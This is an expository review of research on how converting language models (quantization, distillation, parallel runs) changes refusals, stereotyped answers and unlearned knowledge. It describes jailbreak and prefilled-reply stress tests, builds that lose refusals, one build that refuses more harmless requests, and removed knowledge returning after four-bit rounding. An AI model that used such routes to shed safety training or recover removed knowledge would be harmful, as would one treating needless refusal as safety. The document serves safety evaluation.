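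Correcting a fault can also cause trouble, because users may depend on it. Feathers describes users who regarded a bug as a feature. Hyrum's law, named after the software engineer Hyrum Wright, is the rule of thumb that once a system has enough users, somebody will depend on each of its observable behaviours, whatever the documentation promises. For example, if a program happens to return names in alphabetical order, another team may build a search that works only on sorted lists, and that search will break if a new version changes the order. Engineers therefore have a reason to find out who uses a behaviour before they change it.

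### Parallel runs for language models

A developer could run a converted model in the same way, sending it real requests but showing users only the original model's answers. Suppose the original model stops to ask about changed bank details on an invoice, but the converted model approves the payment. The developer would find the difference in the log, and no money would have been sent.

Live traffic would also include rare cases. A disposition that appears on one request in 100,000 will probably not appear in a test set of 1,000, but it should appear about 100 times in 10 million requests. Those 100 cases are harder to find than GitHub's mismatches for three reasons.

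First, a language model usually picks its tokens partly at random, so it can give different answers to the same prompt. Suppose the original model refuses a borderline request 70% of the time. Two runs of that model will disagree 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). If a converted model refuses only 50% of the time, it will disagree with the original 50% of the time. The refusal rate has fallen by 20 percentage points, but the disagreement rate has risen by only 8. Developers therefore need to run both models several times on the same prompts and compare their rates, using statistics suited to paired results. Always taking the most probable token would remove the randomness, but it would test only one of the many answers that users might get.

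Second, two answers can use different words and mean the same thing, so a person or another model has to judge whether a difference matters. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of 10 million pairs, the developer gets about 100,000 false alarms, which make the 100 interesting cases hard to find. The judge also needs instructions on what to look for. GitHub's comparison caught the missing step even though nobody had thought of it, because any difference in the result counted. A judge that looks only for refusals will accept an answer that has lost an important warning. Broader instructions would catch more of these changes but also produce more false alarms.

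In conversations and long tasks, the user replies to the original model's answer, so the converted model always continues from text the original produced, like a student distilled on its teacher's text. To see what the converted model does after a bad first step, the developer has to let it continue from its own output, in a simulation or with a small group of users.

Third, the original model may be wrong. In two of the five cases in the table, GitHub's engineers fixed a fault in Git, and GitHub's *Scientist* (2015) notes that comparisons sometimes lead teams to correct the old system. If the original model refuses harmless questions about medicine doses and the converted model answers them, a score that counts every difference as damage will penalize an improvement, so someone has to decide which differences to keep. Hyrum's law applies here too, because a company's software might detect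 the original model's refusals by looking for its usual opening phrase, and many people had grown attached to GPT-4o's manner before OpenAI replaced it in 2025.

A cautious approach is to match the old behaviour first and correct its faults later, so that each change has a known cause. But temporary copies of old behaviour can last. When GitHub moved to merge-ort, it used a setting that made the new code behave like libgit2. According to a later note from merge-ort's developers, this temporary measure stayed for years longer than intended. The setting happened to avoid a merge-ort bug that made some merges fail, which helps explain why nobody had noticed the bug earlier.

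## Refusals after quantization to four bits

People who run a chat model on a phone or laptop usually run a four-bit copy. Often a volunteer or another company made the copy, and the developer tested only the original. Researchers have checked whether such copies still refuse the same requests. Some found fewer refusals, some found more, and some found almost no change.

Part of the disagreement comes from treating all four-bit builds as equivalent. A build is a quantized file made from one model with one method and one set of options, and two four-bit builds of the same model can behave differently. Researchers also count changes in different ways. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, addressed both problems in a study of three chat models with 3 to 4 billion parameters: Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3-4B. Kaya specified the main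 tests before collecting the data for them.

In the first of two main tests, the models received 400 jailbreak prompts, written to get a model to do something it would normally refuse. In the second, the test software began a compliant reply to each of 562 harmful requests, and the model had to continue it. Refusals depend heavily on the first few words of a reply, so the second test should reveal any weakening early. It isn't a realistic attack, because anyone who has a model's weights can remove its safety training directly.

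### Why a changed answer is not yet evidence

Kaya gave each original model and its quantized builds the same prompts and always took the most probable next token, so random sampling did not affect the replies. A larger language model then judged whether each reply did what the prompt asked.

Two numbers summarize such a comparison. The paired shift is the difference between the two models' rates on the same prompts. Churn is the share of prompts on which their labels differ. If a quantized model refuses ten requests that the original accepted and accepts ten that the original refused, the paired shift is zero, but churn counts all 20 changes.

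Some churn occurs even when nothing important has changed. To measure it, Kaya made a null build of each model, a version that should behave like the original. These null builds used eight bits per weight, which makes the rounding steps 17 times finer than at four bits, and they predicted ordinary text almost exactly as well as the originals. Yet in the test with a reply already begun, 65–93% of their replies differed from the original's by at least one token, and the judge's label changed on 3–10% of requests. The largest paired shift in refusal rate was only 1.2 points, and all three confidence intervals included zero.

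Kaya attributes the changes to how close many of these replies were to the boundary between complying and refusing. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a small rounding error can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the reply follows from that choice. Some replies switch to refusal and others to compliance, so the total number of refusals changes little.

At four bits, churn about doubled. The label changed on 104 of the 562 requests for Llama-3.2-3B, but 52 changed in each direction, so the paired shift was zero. When Kaya also ran the test with random sampling, two runs of the original Llama model disagreed on 18.9% of requests, while a run of the original and a run of the four-bit build disagreed on 19.4%. The four-bit build is therefore hard to tell apart from a second run of the original by churn alone.

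A large number of changed refusal labels after quantization doesn't necessarily mean that a model refuses less often. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization*, gave 100 harmful prompts to six models and described four-bit Llama-3.2-1B as severely degraded, partly because its refusal label changed on 21% of the prompts. But the build lost refusals on only 5% of the prompts. If both figures refer to the same 100 prompts, the other 16 changes were new refusals. By the same arithmetic, the six four-bit builds together lost 34 refusals and gained 46. These totals don't show that the builds became safer, because Li and colleagues detected refusals by keywords such as "dangerous", which can also appear in a helpful answer that includes a warning.

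Low churn can also hide a loss of accuracy. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) tested quantized reward models, which score other models' answers during training. A four-bit build of one model changed 3.99% of its decisions, but its accuracy moved by only 0.03 points because the good and bad changes balanced. A build of another model changed fewer decisions, 3.55%, yet lost 1.54 points of accuracy. In 76 of those changes the original was right and the quantized model was wrong (negative flips), and only 30 went the other way.

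### Llama-3.2-3B: fewer successful jailbreaks

On the 400 jailbreak prompts, the original Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% and its four-bit build with 34.8%. The published rates and the number of changes give the full breakdown:

| | Four-bit build complied | Four-bit build did not |
|---|---|---|
| Original complied | 126 | 54 |
| Original did not | 13 | 207 |

The two models agreed on 333 of the 400 prompts, so the difference in their refusal rates comes entirely from the other 67. Of these, 54 differed in one direction and 13 in the other, which gives a net shift of (54 − 13)/400, or about 10.3 percentage points.

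The exact McNemar test measures how surprising this split is. If quantization had no net effect, each of the 67 changes would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 54 to 13 is

$$p = 2\sum_{k=0}^{13}\binom{67}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{67} \approx 4.5\times 10^{-7},$$

or about one in 2.2 million. Using the same prompts for both models also makes the estimate more precise. The standard error of the shift is about 2.0 points, compared with 3.4 if each model had received its own 400 prompts.

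The null build shifted by only 1.3 points, and its interval included zero. The drop in compliance was about the same when Kaya allowed replies to run three times as long. The drop was 7.2 points when a second judge model classified replies by whether they were unsafe rather than whether they did what the prompt asked. On SORRY-Bench, compliance fell by 5.0 points.

### Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3-4B

Qwen2.5-3B changed in the opposite direction, and only in the test where its reply had already been started. The original model continued into harmful content on 18.0% of the requests, and the four-bit version did so on 24.2%. The label changed on 101 requests, towards harm on 68 and away from it on 33.

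| Paired shift in compliance at four bits (points) | Reply already begun | Jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0 | −10.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | +6.2 | −2.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | −1.6 | +3.8 |

Only the −10.3 and the +6.2 were statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

Kaya also labelled 800 of the replies by hand without seeing which build had produced them. For Qwen2.5-3B, these labels gave a much larger shift of 19.4 points (95% interval 6.0 to 33.4). One reason is that the software cut replies off after 128 tokens. The judge usually counted a reply as harmful only if the harmful content had appeared by then, while Kaya counted replies that had clearly begun to provide it.

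The interval is wide because of how Kaya sampled. Kaya labelled all 101 pairs in which the judge had found a change, but only 25 of the 393 pairs in which it had rated both replies harmless. Each of those 25 stands for about 16 requests and can move the estimate by 2.8 points. The 101 pairs account for about 4.4 of the 19.4 points, and the rest comes from small samples. The human labels strongly support the direction of the shift but leave its size uncertain.

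Qwen3-4B had no significant shift in either test. It came closest on the jailbreak prompts. In a preliminary set of 200, its four-bit build complied 10.0 points more often, which looked very convincing by itself (p = 0.0002). On the 400 new prompts, the shift shrank to 3.8 points and was not significant after the correction. When researchers look at many models and report the most striking change, it often shrinks on new prompts. Llama-3.2-3B's drop also shrank, from 14.5 points to 10.3.

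The result for Qwen3-4B doesn't rule out a change, because its four-bit build complied 3.8 points more often on SORRY-Bench, with an interval that excluded zero.

### Is it the size of the rounding error or its pattern?

Perhaps refusal is fragile, and any disturbance as large as four-bit rounding would have had the same effect. If so, the direction of the shift would be a property of the model, and every four-bit build of Llama-3.2-3B would tend to refuse more. Alternatively, the effect might depend on exactly which weights rounding raised and lowered.

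Kaya separated these explanations by disturbing the weights in other ways. Take again the weight that rounding moved from 0.34 to 0.30. Write $W$ for all the original weights and $E$ for all the rounding errors, so that the four-bit build is $W + E$. Kaya built the following alternatives:

- The mirrored build, $W - E$, reverses every error, so the weight becomes 0.38.
- Three shuffled builds keep the same errors but exchange them among the weights in each group of 64.
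- Three Gaussian builds replace the errors with random noise, scaled so that the total size for each row of weights stays the same.
- Two rescaled builds apply half or twice the real error, so the weight becomes 0.32 or 0.26.

Kaya ran them in the two cases where quantization had caused a significant shift:

| Build | Qwen2.5-3B, reply already begun | Llama-3.2-3B, jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|
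| Real four-bit build | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Mirrored | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Gaussian | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |
| Half the error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Twice the error | +10.7 | −17.8 |

The effect of rounding depends on the particular errors it introduces as well as their size. The mirrored, shuffled and Gaussian builds disturb the weights exactly as much as real rounding does, but the mirrored builds moved the model in the opposite direction from the real build. The six shuffled and Gaussian builds averaged +0.4 points for Qwen2.5-3B and −1.1 for Llama-3.2-3B, neither clearly different from zero. Enlarging the real error increased each shift roughly in proportion.

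This is expected if compliance changes approximately linearly with small changes to the weights. Each error then slightly raises or lowers the compliance rate. In the real builds, these effects happened to add up to a clear shift. Reversing the errors reverses the shift, and scrambling them makes the effects mostly cancel.

The evidence is stronger for Qwen2.5-3B than for Llama-3.2-3B. Llama's three shuffled builds averaged −4.8 points, almost half the real shift, so some property of the errors within each group may matter even when they are applied to the wrong weights. Neither mirrored build differed significantly from its original, although both differed clearly from the real four-bit build. Six random builds per model is also a small sample.

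Other results also count against size as the explanation. Quantizing Qwen2.5-3B to MXFP4, a different four-bit format, harmed its prediction of ordinary text more but changed its rate by only −0.7 points. AWQ, a common method that uses calibration text, produced a build with exactly as many bits per weight as the default. It reproduced Qwen2.5-3B's shift (+4.8 points) but not Llama-3.2-3B's (+1.0). Q4_K_M, a popular format from the llama.cpp project, shifted neither model's rate significantly.

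Ordinary quality checks can miss a change in refusals. The build with half the error gave the tokens of the original Llama model's harmless replies only about 0.5% less probability on average, which a developer would probably not notice, but its compliance rate on jailbreak prompts fell by 5.8 percentage points.

Kaya also measured the models' activations along the refusal direction. The real error moved them as expected, towards refusal in Llama-3.2-3B and away from it in Qwen2.5-3B. But the activations moved by similar amounts in several builds whose behaviour hadn't changed, so a developer can't use this measurement to decide which builds to trust.

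### Why fewer jailbreaks did not mean better judgement

Llama-3.2-3B's four-bit build seems to have become more likely to refuse requests written in the style of jailbreaks, whether or not they are harmful. It may look safer as a result, but better recognition of harmful requests would not have made it refuse more harmless ones. Kaya tested both versions on 210 harmless requests in the style of jailbreaks. The original refused 9.5% of them, fully or in part, and the four-bit build refused 15.2%. On 250 plainly worded safe requests, the refusal rate hardly changed.

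A calculation from signal detection theory supports this reading. The theory measures separately how well a model tells harmful prompts from harmless ones and how readily it refuses. The first measure, sensitivity or $d'$, is the difference between the refusal rates on the two kinds of prompt after each rate is converted to a position on a standard normal curve. The original Llama model failed to comply with 55.0% of the harmful jailbreak prompts and refused 9.5% of the harmless ones, which gives $d' = 0.13 - (-1.31) = 1.44$. For the four-bit build the rates were 65.3% and 15.2%, which give $d' = 0.39 - (-1.03) = 1.42$. The four-bit build therefore has almost the same sensitivity as the original but a lower threshold for refusing.

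The calculation is rough, because Kaya's judge used slightly different instructions for harmful and harmless prompts. The rise in refusals of harmless requests rests on only 22 changed labels, 17 towards refusal and 5 away from it, and Kaya had not planned that test in advance. But there is no sign that the build got better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. Someone who measured only successful jailbreaks would have recorded a safety gain and missed the rise in refusals of legitimate requests.

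### Good quality scores and lost refusals

Developers often check a quantized model's quality first and test its safety only if something looks wrong. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested this shortcut on 51 combinations of model and number format, using six models with up to about 7 billion parameters. One of the quality measures was BERTScore, which measures how close the words of an answer are in meaning to those of a reference answer.

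Kadadekar looked for builds that refused harmful requests less often, by at least 10 points, while their quality rose or fell by no more than 2 points. Nine builds met these criteria, and their refusals fell by 12 to 68 points. In the worst case, a four-bit build of Llama-3.2-1B, refusals fell by 68 points while BERTScore rose by 8.5. The rise may only mean that the build's wording had moved closer to the reference answers, but a developer who looked only at that score would have approved the build.

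Of the nine builds that met the criteria, seven were among the 11 four-bit builds made with AWQ or GPTQ, another method that uses calibration text. The other two had fewer than four bits. None of the six Q4_K_M builds met the criteria, and their refusal rates, as scored by a judge model, changed by at most 2.7 points. Refusal rates for the eight-bit builds, which serve as a rough baseline for no change, changed by up to 2.6 points.

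The size of the losses depends partly on how one scores refusals. With the same judge model, the largest change in any GPTQ build was 51 points, not 68. But when a second, stronger judge relabelled 11,470 answers, all nine builds still met the criteria, though no human checked the labels.

Kadadekar found no quality measure that could replace a safety test. For every pairing of a quality measure with a safety measure, the two rose together in some models and moved in opposite directions in others. Internal measurements were no more useful, because the refusal direction had barely turned in any of the builds Kadadekar examined, including those that had lost most of their refusals. The wording of the refusals was more informative, because the failing builds tended to replace their stock opening phrases with more varied ones. Kadadekar used this change to build a screening score that flagged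 every dangerous build, but set its thresholds using the same 51 combinations, so it might do worse on new models.

### Stereotypes that refusal tests cannot catch

Even a direct refusal test covers only one kind of behaviour. In *QuantiBias*, Ferrara (2026) quantized Qwen3.6-27B to several levels between about five bits and one bit per weight. At every level, the model refused about 98% of directly harmful requests and chose the unbiased answer to about 97% of multiple-choice questions about stereotypes.

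Ferrara then asked the model, which had passed the usual tests, open-ended questions in eight languages. In one question, a user planning workshops in Lisbon and Havana asked whether to keep to a strict schedule in each city. An independent judge model found a stereotype in 23.8% of the answers at four bits, 26.7% at two bits and 26.6% at one bit.

These figures don't show that quantization caused the stereotypes, because Ferrara did not run this test on the full-precision model, which might also have produced stereotypes in 24% of its answers. The closest available baseline is a smaller comparison of five other models at eight, four and two bits. The independent judge found stereotypes in 20–30% of their answers, and every change between eight bits and two was within the margin of error. In an article for a general audience, *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship* (Ferrara, 2026),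 Ferrara accepts that a rise with compression is the less certain claim, but still concludes that a model can pass every test and reach users "measurably more biased". That conclusion is unproven without a full-precision baseline.

The results depend heavily on the judge. Another judge, a small model from the same family as the one under test, found stereotypes in only 4.2% of the four-bit answers and 7.8% of the one-bit answers. Some of the answers it flagged are debatable. One user had asked for a social media post criticizing Republicans, and the flagged sentence accused them of preaching limited government while demanding subsidies, which is roughly what the user wanted. A second set of open-ended questions provides better evidence that bias rises below four bits. Both judges found more bias at two bits than at four, and the independent judge's rate rose from 13.5% to 23.0%.

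Ferrara also offers an explanation of why some behaviours would survive quantization better than others. At each choice, the model prefers one continuation to another by some margin $m$, and rounding adds an error to that margin. If the errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the probability that rounding reverses the choice is

$$\Phi\left(-\frac{m}{\sigma}\right),$$

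where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a margin of $3\sigma$, the choice reverses about 0.1% of the time, but with a margin of $0.5\sigma$ it reverses 31% of the time. Removing one bit doubles the rounding step and so doubles $\sigma$, which raises these figures to 7% and 40%. Safety training directly rewards refusing plainly harmful requests, so those refusals probably have wide margins. It may never have rewarded leaving a stereotype out of travel advice.

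If this is right, a test on which the original refuses 98% of requests detects change poorly, because few of its prompts are near the boundary. Kaya's jailbreak prompts, 45% of which the original Llama model accepted, were much more sensitive. But Kaya's results cast some doubt on the formula's assumption that rounding is random noise with an average of zero. The errors in any one build are fixed, so they can push many prompts in the same direction, toward either refusal or acceptance. The margin helps explain which prompts' outcomes are likely to change, and the particular error determines the direction of the change.

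### Why another audit found four bits mostly safe

Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, reached a more reassuring conclusion. They tested nine models at full precision, eight bits and four bits, and varied the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. Six judge models labelled about 322,000 responses. At four bits, attacks succeeded no more often than before quantization in seven of the nine models. The clear exception was SmolLM3-3B, the weakest at the start, where the success rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%.

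The paper considers random sampling a larger risk than quantization. At the highest temperature, its measure of unstable decisions reached 53.0% for vulnerable models, even where the average success rate changed little. Quantization and high temperature did not systematically worsen each other's effects. The paper advises that standard four-bit quantization can be reasonable for a model with strong safety training, but that anyone who makes safety claims at high temperatures should sample several answers to each prompt.

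This audit is a good reason not to assume that quantization usually destroys refusals. But "no more often than before" includes models in which attacks succeeded less often, and Llama-3.2-3B in Kaya's study would have counted as a model that kept its refusals. Measuring attack success cannot detect whether a model has started refusing harmless requests.

The audits' results also conflict for the same methods. Prasad and Pal made their four-bit builds with AWQ, which produced three of Kadadekar's nine dangerous builds. For Llama-3.2-3B, Kadadekar found that AWQ cut refusals by 23 points and GPTQ by 21. Kaya tested the same model with different software and prompts, and found no significant change with AWQ and 5.2 points less compliance with GPTQ. The different prompts may explain some of the disagreement. But if the direction of a shift depends on the particular rounding errors, two auditors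 can correctly measure their own GPTQ builds of Llama-3.2-3B and still get opposite results.

### What an evaluation covers

Ferrara concludes that an evaluation is valid only for the version of the model it was run on. This matters for regulation because the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 increasingly rely on developers' evaluations, and a developer may evaluate the full-precision model but release a quantized one. Ferrara proposes requiring every evaluation to state the precision and configuration of the model tested.

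The record needs to identify the exact file, for example by a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes whenever the file does. The number of bits would not be enough. A build of Qwen3.6-27B labelled as two-bit used 2.8 bits per weight, because the method stored some parts of the network more precisely. Even an accurate figure would not have distinguished Kaya's default builds from the AWQ ones, which used the same number of bits per weight.

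Settings outside the model file can also affect refusals. While a model writes, the software keeps a cache of intermediate results for the earlier tokens, and many companies quantize this cache to save memory. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, by Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, reports tests of this on 11 models with up to 72 billion parameters. Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals, while its perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by only 3%. They found no number of bits that was safe for every model.

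Some changes of settings carry less risk than others, so an evaluation can remain useful after a change. None of Kaya's eight-bit builds shifted significantly after correction, and running the full-precision models in different software made no significant difference either. An evaluation of the original is therefore a reasonable basis for predicting how an eight-bit build will behave. It is a much weaker basis at four bits, where neither the quantization method, the number of bits nor the quality scores reliably predicted which builds would change. Methods designed to protect refusals during quantization call for the same caution, because each build they produce has its own errors.

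Testing the build itself takes little compute. Kaya ran the whole study, with dozens of builds, in about 108 hours on one Apple computer with 16 GB of memory. The number of prompts limits what a test can detect. With churn of about 17%, as in the Llama jailbreak test, 400 prompts give an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 5.7 points. Detecting a shift of 2 points with the same reliability would take about 3,300 prompts. Even a large refusal test would not show whether quantization had brought back knowledge that developers had trained the original to forget.

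## Unlearned knowledge after quantization and after distillation

Developers sometimes train a finished model further to remove particular knowledge, such as a private person's details, a copyrighted book or facts useful for making weapons. Researchers call this unlearning, and it costs far less than training a new model without the unwanted text. In one prominent study, quantizing a model after unlearning brought back much of the removed knowledge. In another, distilling a model after unlearning removed the knowledge more thoroughly than unlearning alone.

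Most unlearning methods use a forget set, which contains the knowledge to remove, and a retain set, which samples what the model should still know. Training then minimizes

$$L_{\text{forget}}(\theta) + \lambda\, L_{\text{retain}}(\theta),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights. The first term penalizes the model for remembering the forget set, the second penalizes it for losing the rest, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. The simplest first term reverses ordinary training, making the forget text less likely instead of more likely. Used without the second term, it can wreck the model. When Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, tried this, the model's score on the knowledge it was supposed to keep fell to zero.

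### What came back at four bits

Zhang and colleagues used the MUSE benchmark, which covers BBC news articles and the Harry Potter novels. For each collection, MUSE includes a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on both the forget set and the retain set, and another fine-tuned on only the retain set. The second model shows how a model scores without training on the forget set. The researchers applied six unlearning methods to the first model and quantized the resulting models.

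One test gives the model the beginning of a passage and scores how closely its continuation matches the real text. These are the scores on the novels for one of the six methods:

| Model | Full precision | Eight bits | Four bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| After unlearning | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| Never trained on the novels | 14.3 | not reported | 13.6 |

At full precision, the unlearned model scored like one that had never trained on the novels. When quantized to four bits, it reproduced them almost as well as a four-bit copy of the model before unlearning. Its score on the retain set also rose from 33.7 to 51.3, although quantization normally lowers such scores. That four-bit copy scored 50.5, so quantization seems to have undone both the forgetting and its side effects on the retain set.

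Zhang and colleagues describe this case as a rise in retained knowledge from 13% to about 89%. The 89% figure matches 75.6 divided by 85.3, the quantized model's score before unlearning. Dividing 75.6 by the full-precision score of 99.8 instead gives 76%. They report that average retained knowledge rose from 21% to 83% for methods with a retain term.

These shares can exaggerate how much came back, because a model that never saw the forget text doesn't score zero. On questions about the novels, the four-bit model that had never trained on them scored 24.1, or 65% of the 36.8 scored by the four-bit model before unlearning. The continuation test is more convincing because the same comparison gives only 16%.

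### Why rounding can undo unlearning

Unlearning usually changes the weights very little, to avoid damaging the model. Zhang and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00001, a thirtieth of the peak rate used to train Llama-3-8B. They argue that the rounding in quantization often erases such small changes.

If unlearning moves a weight from 0.34 to 0.33 and the four-bit levels are 0.1 apart, both values round to 0.3 and the change disappears. Eight-bit levels over the same range are 0.00625 apart, so the two values round to 0.3375 and 0.33125, and most of the change remains. This would explain why eight-bit models kept their unlearning.

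Some changes do survive at four bits. A weight that moves from 0.355 to 0.345 crosses the boundary at 0.35, so its rounded value drops from 0.4 to 0.3. If the weights are spread evenly between levels, a change of size $|\delta|$ crosses a boundary with probability $|\delta|/\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the step and $|\delta|$ is smaller than $\Delta$. For a change of 0.01 and a step of 0.1, the probability is 10%. Rounding therefore removes the change from about 90% of the weights and makes it ten times larger in the rest.

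The average change stays the same, so it isn't obvious that the effect of unlearning should vanish. Another possibility is that unlearning is so fragile that any disturbance as large as rounding would disrupt it. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) supports this idea. Its method trains the model so that small weight changes barely affect forgetting, and less knowledge returned after quantization to four bits.

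Kaya's technique of replacing rounding errors with random ones could help distinguish between the explanations. Random errors of the same size would leave the small unlearning changes in place, so if the knowledge came back anyway, fragility would be the better explanation.

Larger changes to the weights should help under either explanation. Zhang and colleagues raised the learning rate tenfold and updated only the parts of the network most relevant to the forget set. With the method in the table, the continuation score then stayed at about 16 after four-bit quantization, but the quantized model's retain score was 35.5 instead of 51.3. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) also aims for larger changes, by restricting the update to fewer dimensions.

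### Later tests of the quantization result

Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, reproduced the effect with one unlearning method on the Harry Potter novels. The model's score on questions about the novels rose from 2.1 to 30.3 after quantization to four bits and did not change at eight bits.

Fan and colleagues found no such effect on WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark of knowledge that could help someone build weapons. After unlearning with the same method, the model answered 28% of questions correctly at every precision, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The results may differ because the MUSE models had learned the forget text in recent fine-tuning, whereas the WMDP knowledge came from pretraining. The test may also have missed some remaining knowledge. Fan and colleagues warn that multiple-choice scores can overstate unlearning,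 but they report only such scores for the quantized WMDP models.

Recovery after quantization also depends on the unlearning method. *KUDA* (2026), whose method alters the model's internal representations of the forget set, reports no consistent recovery at four bits on either benchmark. With the method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), question-answering scores on the forget set rose by 9.4 points for news and fell by 5.4 for books. *QUAIL* (2026) found recovery above 80% in some settings with standard unlearning methods.

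*DurableUn* (Khan and Sohel, 2026) raises a more basic objection. Knowledge returned under simulated four-bit rounding when the unlearning was stored in a small set of add-on weights, but not when those weights were first merged into the model. The results are hard to interpret because every eight-bit model scored exactly zero on the forget set, including those in which unlearning had failed. The simulated rounding may have broken the eight-bit models.

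Zhang and colleagues found a real risk, but their 83% figure is an average for particular methods and texts and doesn't predict how much unlearned knowledge a new four-bit model will recover.

### Distillation into a new network

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested whether a student would inherit an ability that its teacher had unlearned. They trained small models from scratch, so they knew what data each had been trained on. One model, with 100 million parameters, learned English and Korean, then unlearned Korean. Another, with 300 million, learned arithmetic, then unlearned multiplication and division. For comparison, they trained other models from scratch on data without any Korean, or without multiplication and division.

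A model that lacks an ability and one that merely doesn't show it can score equally badly on a test. Lee and colleagues therefore retrained each model on the removed material and measured how fast it improved. They expected a model to improve faster if it still had the ability somewhere in its weights.

In their first experiment, they trained two students to match the English-only model's probabilities. One student started as the bilingual model, and the other started with random weights. Both learned to match the teacher almost perfectly, on Korean text as well as English. But the formerly bilingual student relearned Korean quickly, while the other took about as long as the English-only teacher, so matching outputs had not removed the ability from the network that already had it. The arithmetic models showed the same pattern.

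They then used real unlearned models as teachers and trained students from random weights with forward KL. The students relearned the removed abilities much more slowly than their teachers did, and some were nearly as slow as models retrained without the unwanted data. The weakest result came from a teacher that had unlearned badly. That teacher still solved 6.8% of multiplication and division problems and kept only 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction. The best arithmetic teacher scored 1.3% and 80% on the same two sets of problems.

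Training a student from random weights costs about as much computing time as retraining. The advantage is that developers need to label less than 0.01% of the pretraining data to unlearn something, instead of sorting through all of it. To reduce the cost, Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model's weights and repairing them by distillation:

$$\theta_{\text{student}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

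Here $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its scale, and $\alpha$ sets how much of the old model to erase. A higher $\alpha$ slowed relearning but made the repair take more compute. At the strongest setting, the student was as resistant to relearning as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, and took 60–80% of the compute.

The method did less well on a realistic model. Lee and colleagues applied a mild version to Gemma-2-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model from Google, and tested it on WMDP. Relearning slowed down, but the model lost about 4.9 points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Overall, the method did roughly as well as others on these two measures. When they used the amount of damage that had worked well in the small models, MMLU fell to 25%, the level of guessing. Lee and colleagues blame too little training, since they distilled on only 0.015% as much text as Gemma's pretraining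 used. They expect large developers to do better, but didn't test this.

### Suppressed and absent behaviour

These results support a distinction between suppressed and absent behaviour. A behaviour is suppressed if the model no longer shows it but its basis remains in the weights, and absent if the weights lack that basis. Korean was suppressed in the bilingual model trained to imitate the English-only one, but absent from the English-only model itself.

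Quantization modifies a model's existing weights, so it can expose knowledge that had stopped appearing in the model's outputs. When a new network is trained by distillation, it learns from the teacher's outputs and has no direct access to whatever else the teacher's weights contain.

| Conversion | If the behaviour is suppressed | If it is absent |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization | It may return | It should stay absent |
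| Distillation into a new network | The student may never acquire it | It should stay absent |
| Architecture conversion | Its basis may carry over with the copied weights | It should stay absent |

The last row is an inference. Architecture conversion keeps most of the original model's weights, as Lee and colleagues' bilingual student did. Many distilled students also start from existing weights, so knowing that a model was distilled isn't enough to tell whether suppressed knowledge is gone.

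A teacher's outputs can carry hidden information even to a student that starts from random weights. *Dataset distillation for memorized data* (2025) found that students could learn some of a teacher's memorized facts from its probabilities on other examples, even though their training excluded those facts. A teacher that has not fully unlearned something might pass on traces of it in the same way.

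The distinction is also a matter of degree, as the adjustable damage in Lee and colleagues' method suggests, and relearning speed measures it imperfectly. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that models pretrained without certain dangerous material resisted up to 10,000 steps of later training on it. But *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) showed that rescaling a model's weights can change how fast it relearns without changing any of its outputs. With suitable scaling, one of the *Deep Ignorance* models pretrained without the material learned it almost as well, in the same number of steps, as a model already trained on it.

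*DETER* (2026) also found that actively suppressing a subject during pretraining made it harder to learn later than only filtering out the documents did. A model can therefore relearn slowly because something hinders its learning, as well as because it lacks the knowledge. This weakens the claim that Lee and colleagues' students had lost the ability. But the two models they trained to imitate the same teacher still differed, and the obvious explanation is their starting weights.

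### Does this apply to refusals?

A model that refuses to explain how to make a weapon may still know how, because refusal training can suppress harmful answers without removing the knowledge behind them. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect this: safety training mainly changes the start of a response and leaves the probabilities of later tokens close to what they were before. If safety training also changes the weights only slightly, four-bit rounding might erase some of those changes and weaken refusals. This is an inference from the unlearning results.

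The closest direct evidence comes from another test by Zhang and colleagues, who trained a model to say "I do not know" when asked about certain famous people. Training lowered its score on questions about those people from 76.4 to 25.7, but quantizing the model to four bits raised the score to 47.3. Quantization therefore weakened a trained refusal, although the refusal concerned harmless facts.

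Kaya's results show that the loss of earlier training through rounding can't fully explain how quantization affects safety refusals. If rounding simply returned a model to its state before safety training, refusals should fall, but Llama-3.2-3B refused more jailbreak prompts after four-bit quantization. Chat models also get much more training than a short round of unlearning provides, so their refusals may depend on larger changes to the weights. Lost training may explain some of the drops that Kadadekar found, but a drop alone isn't enough evidence of it.

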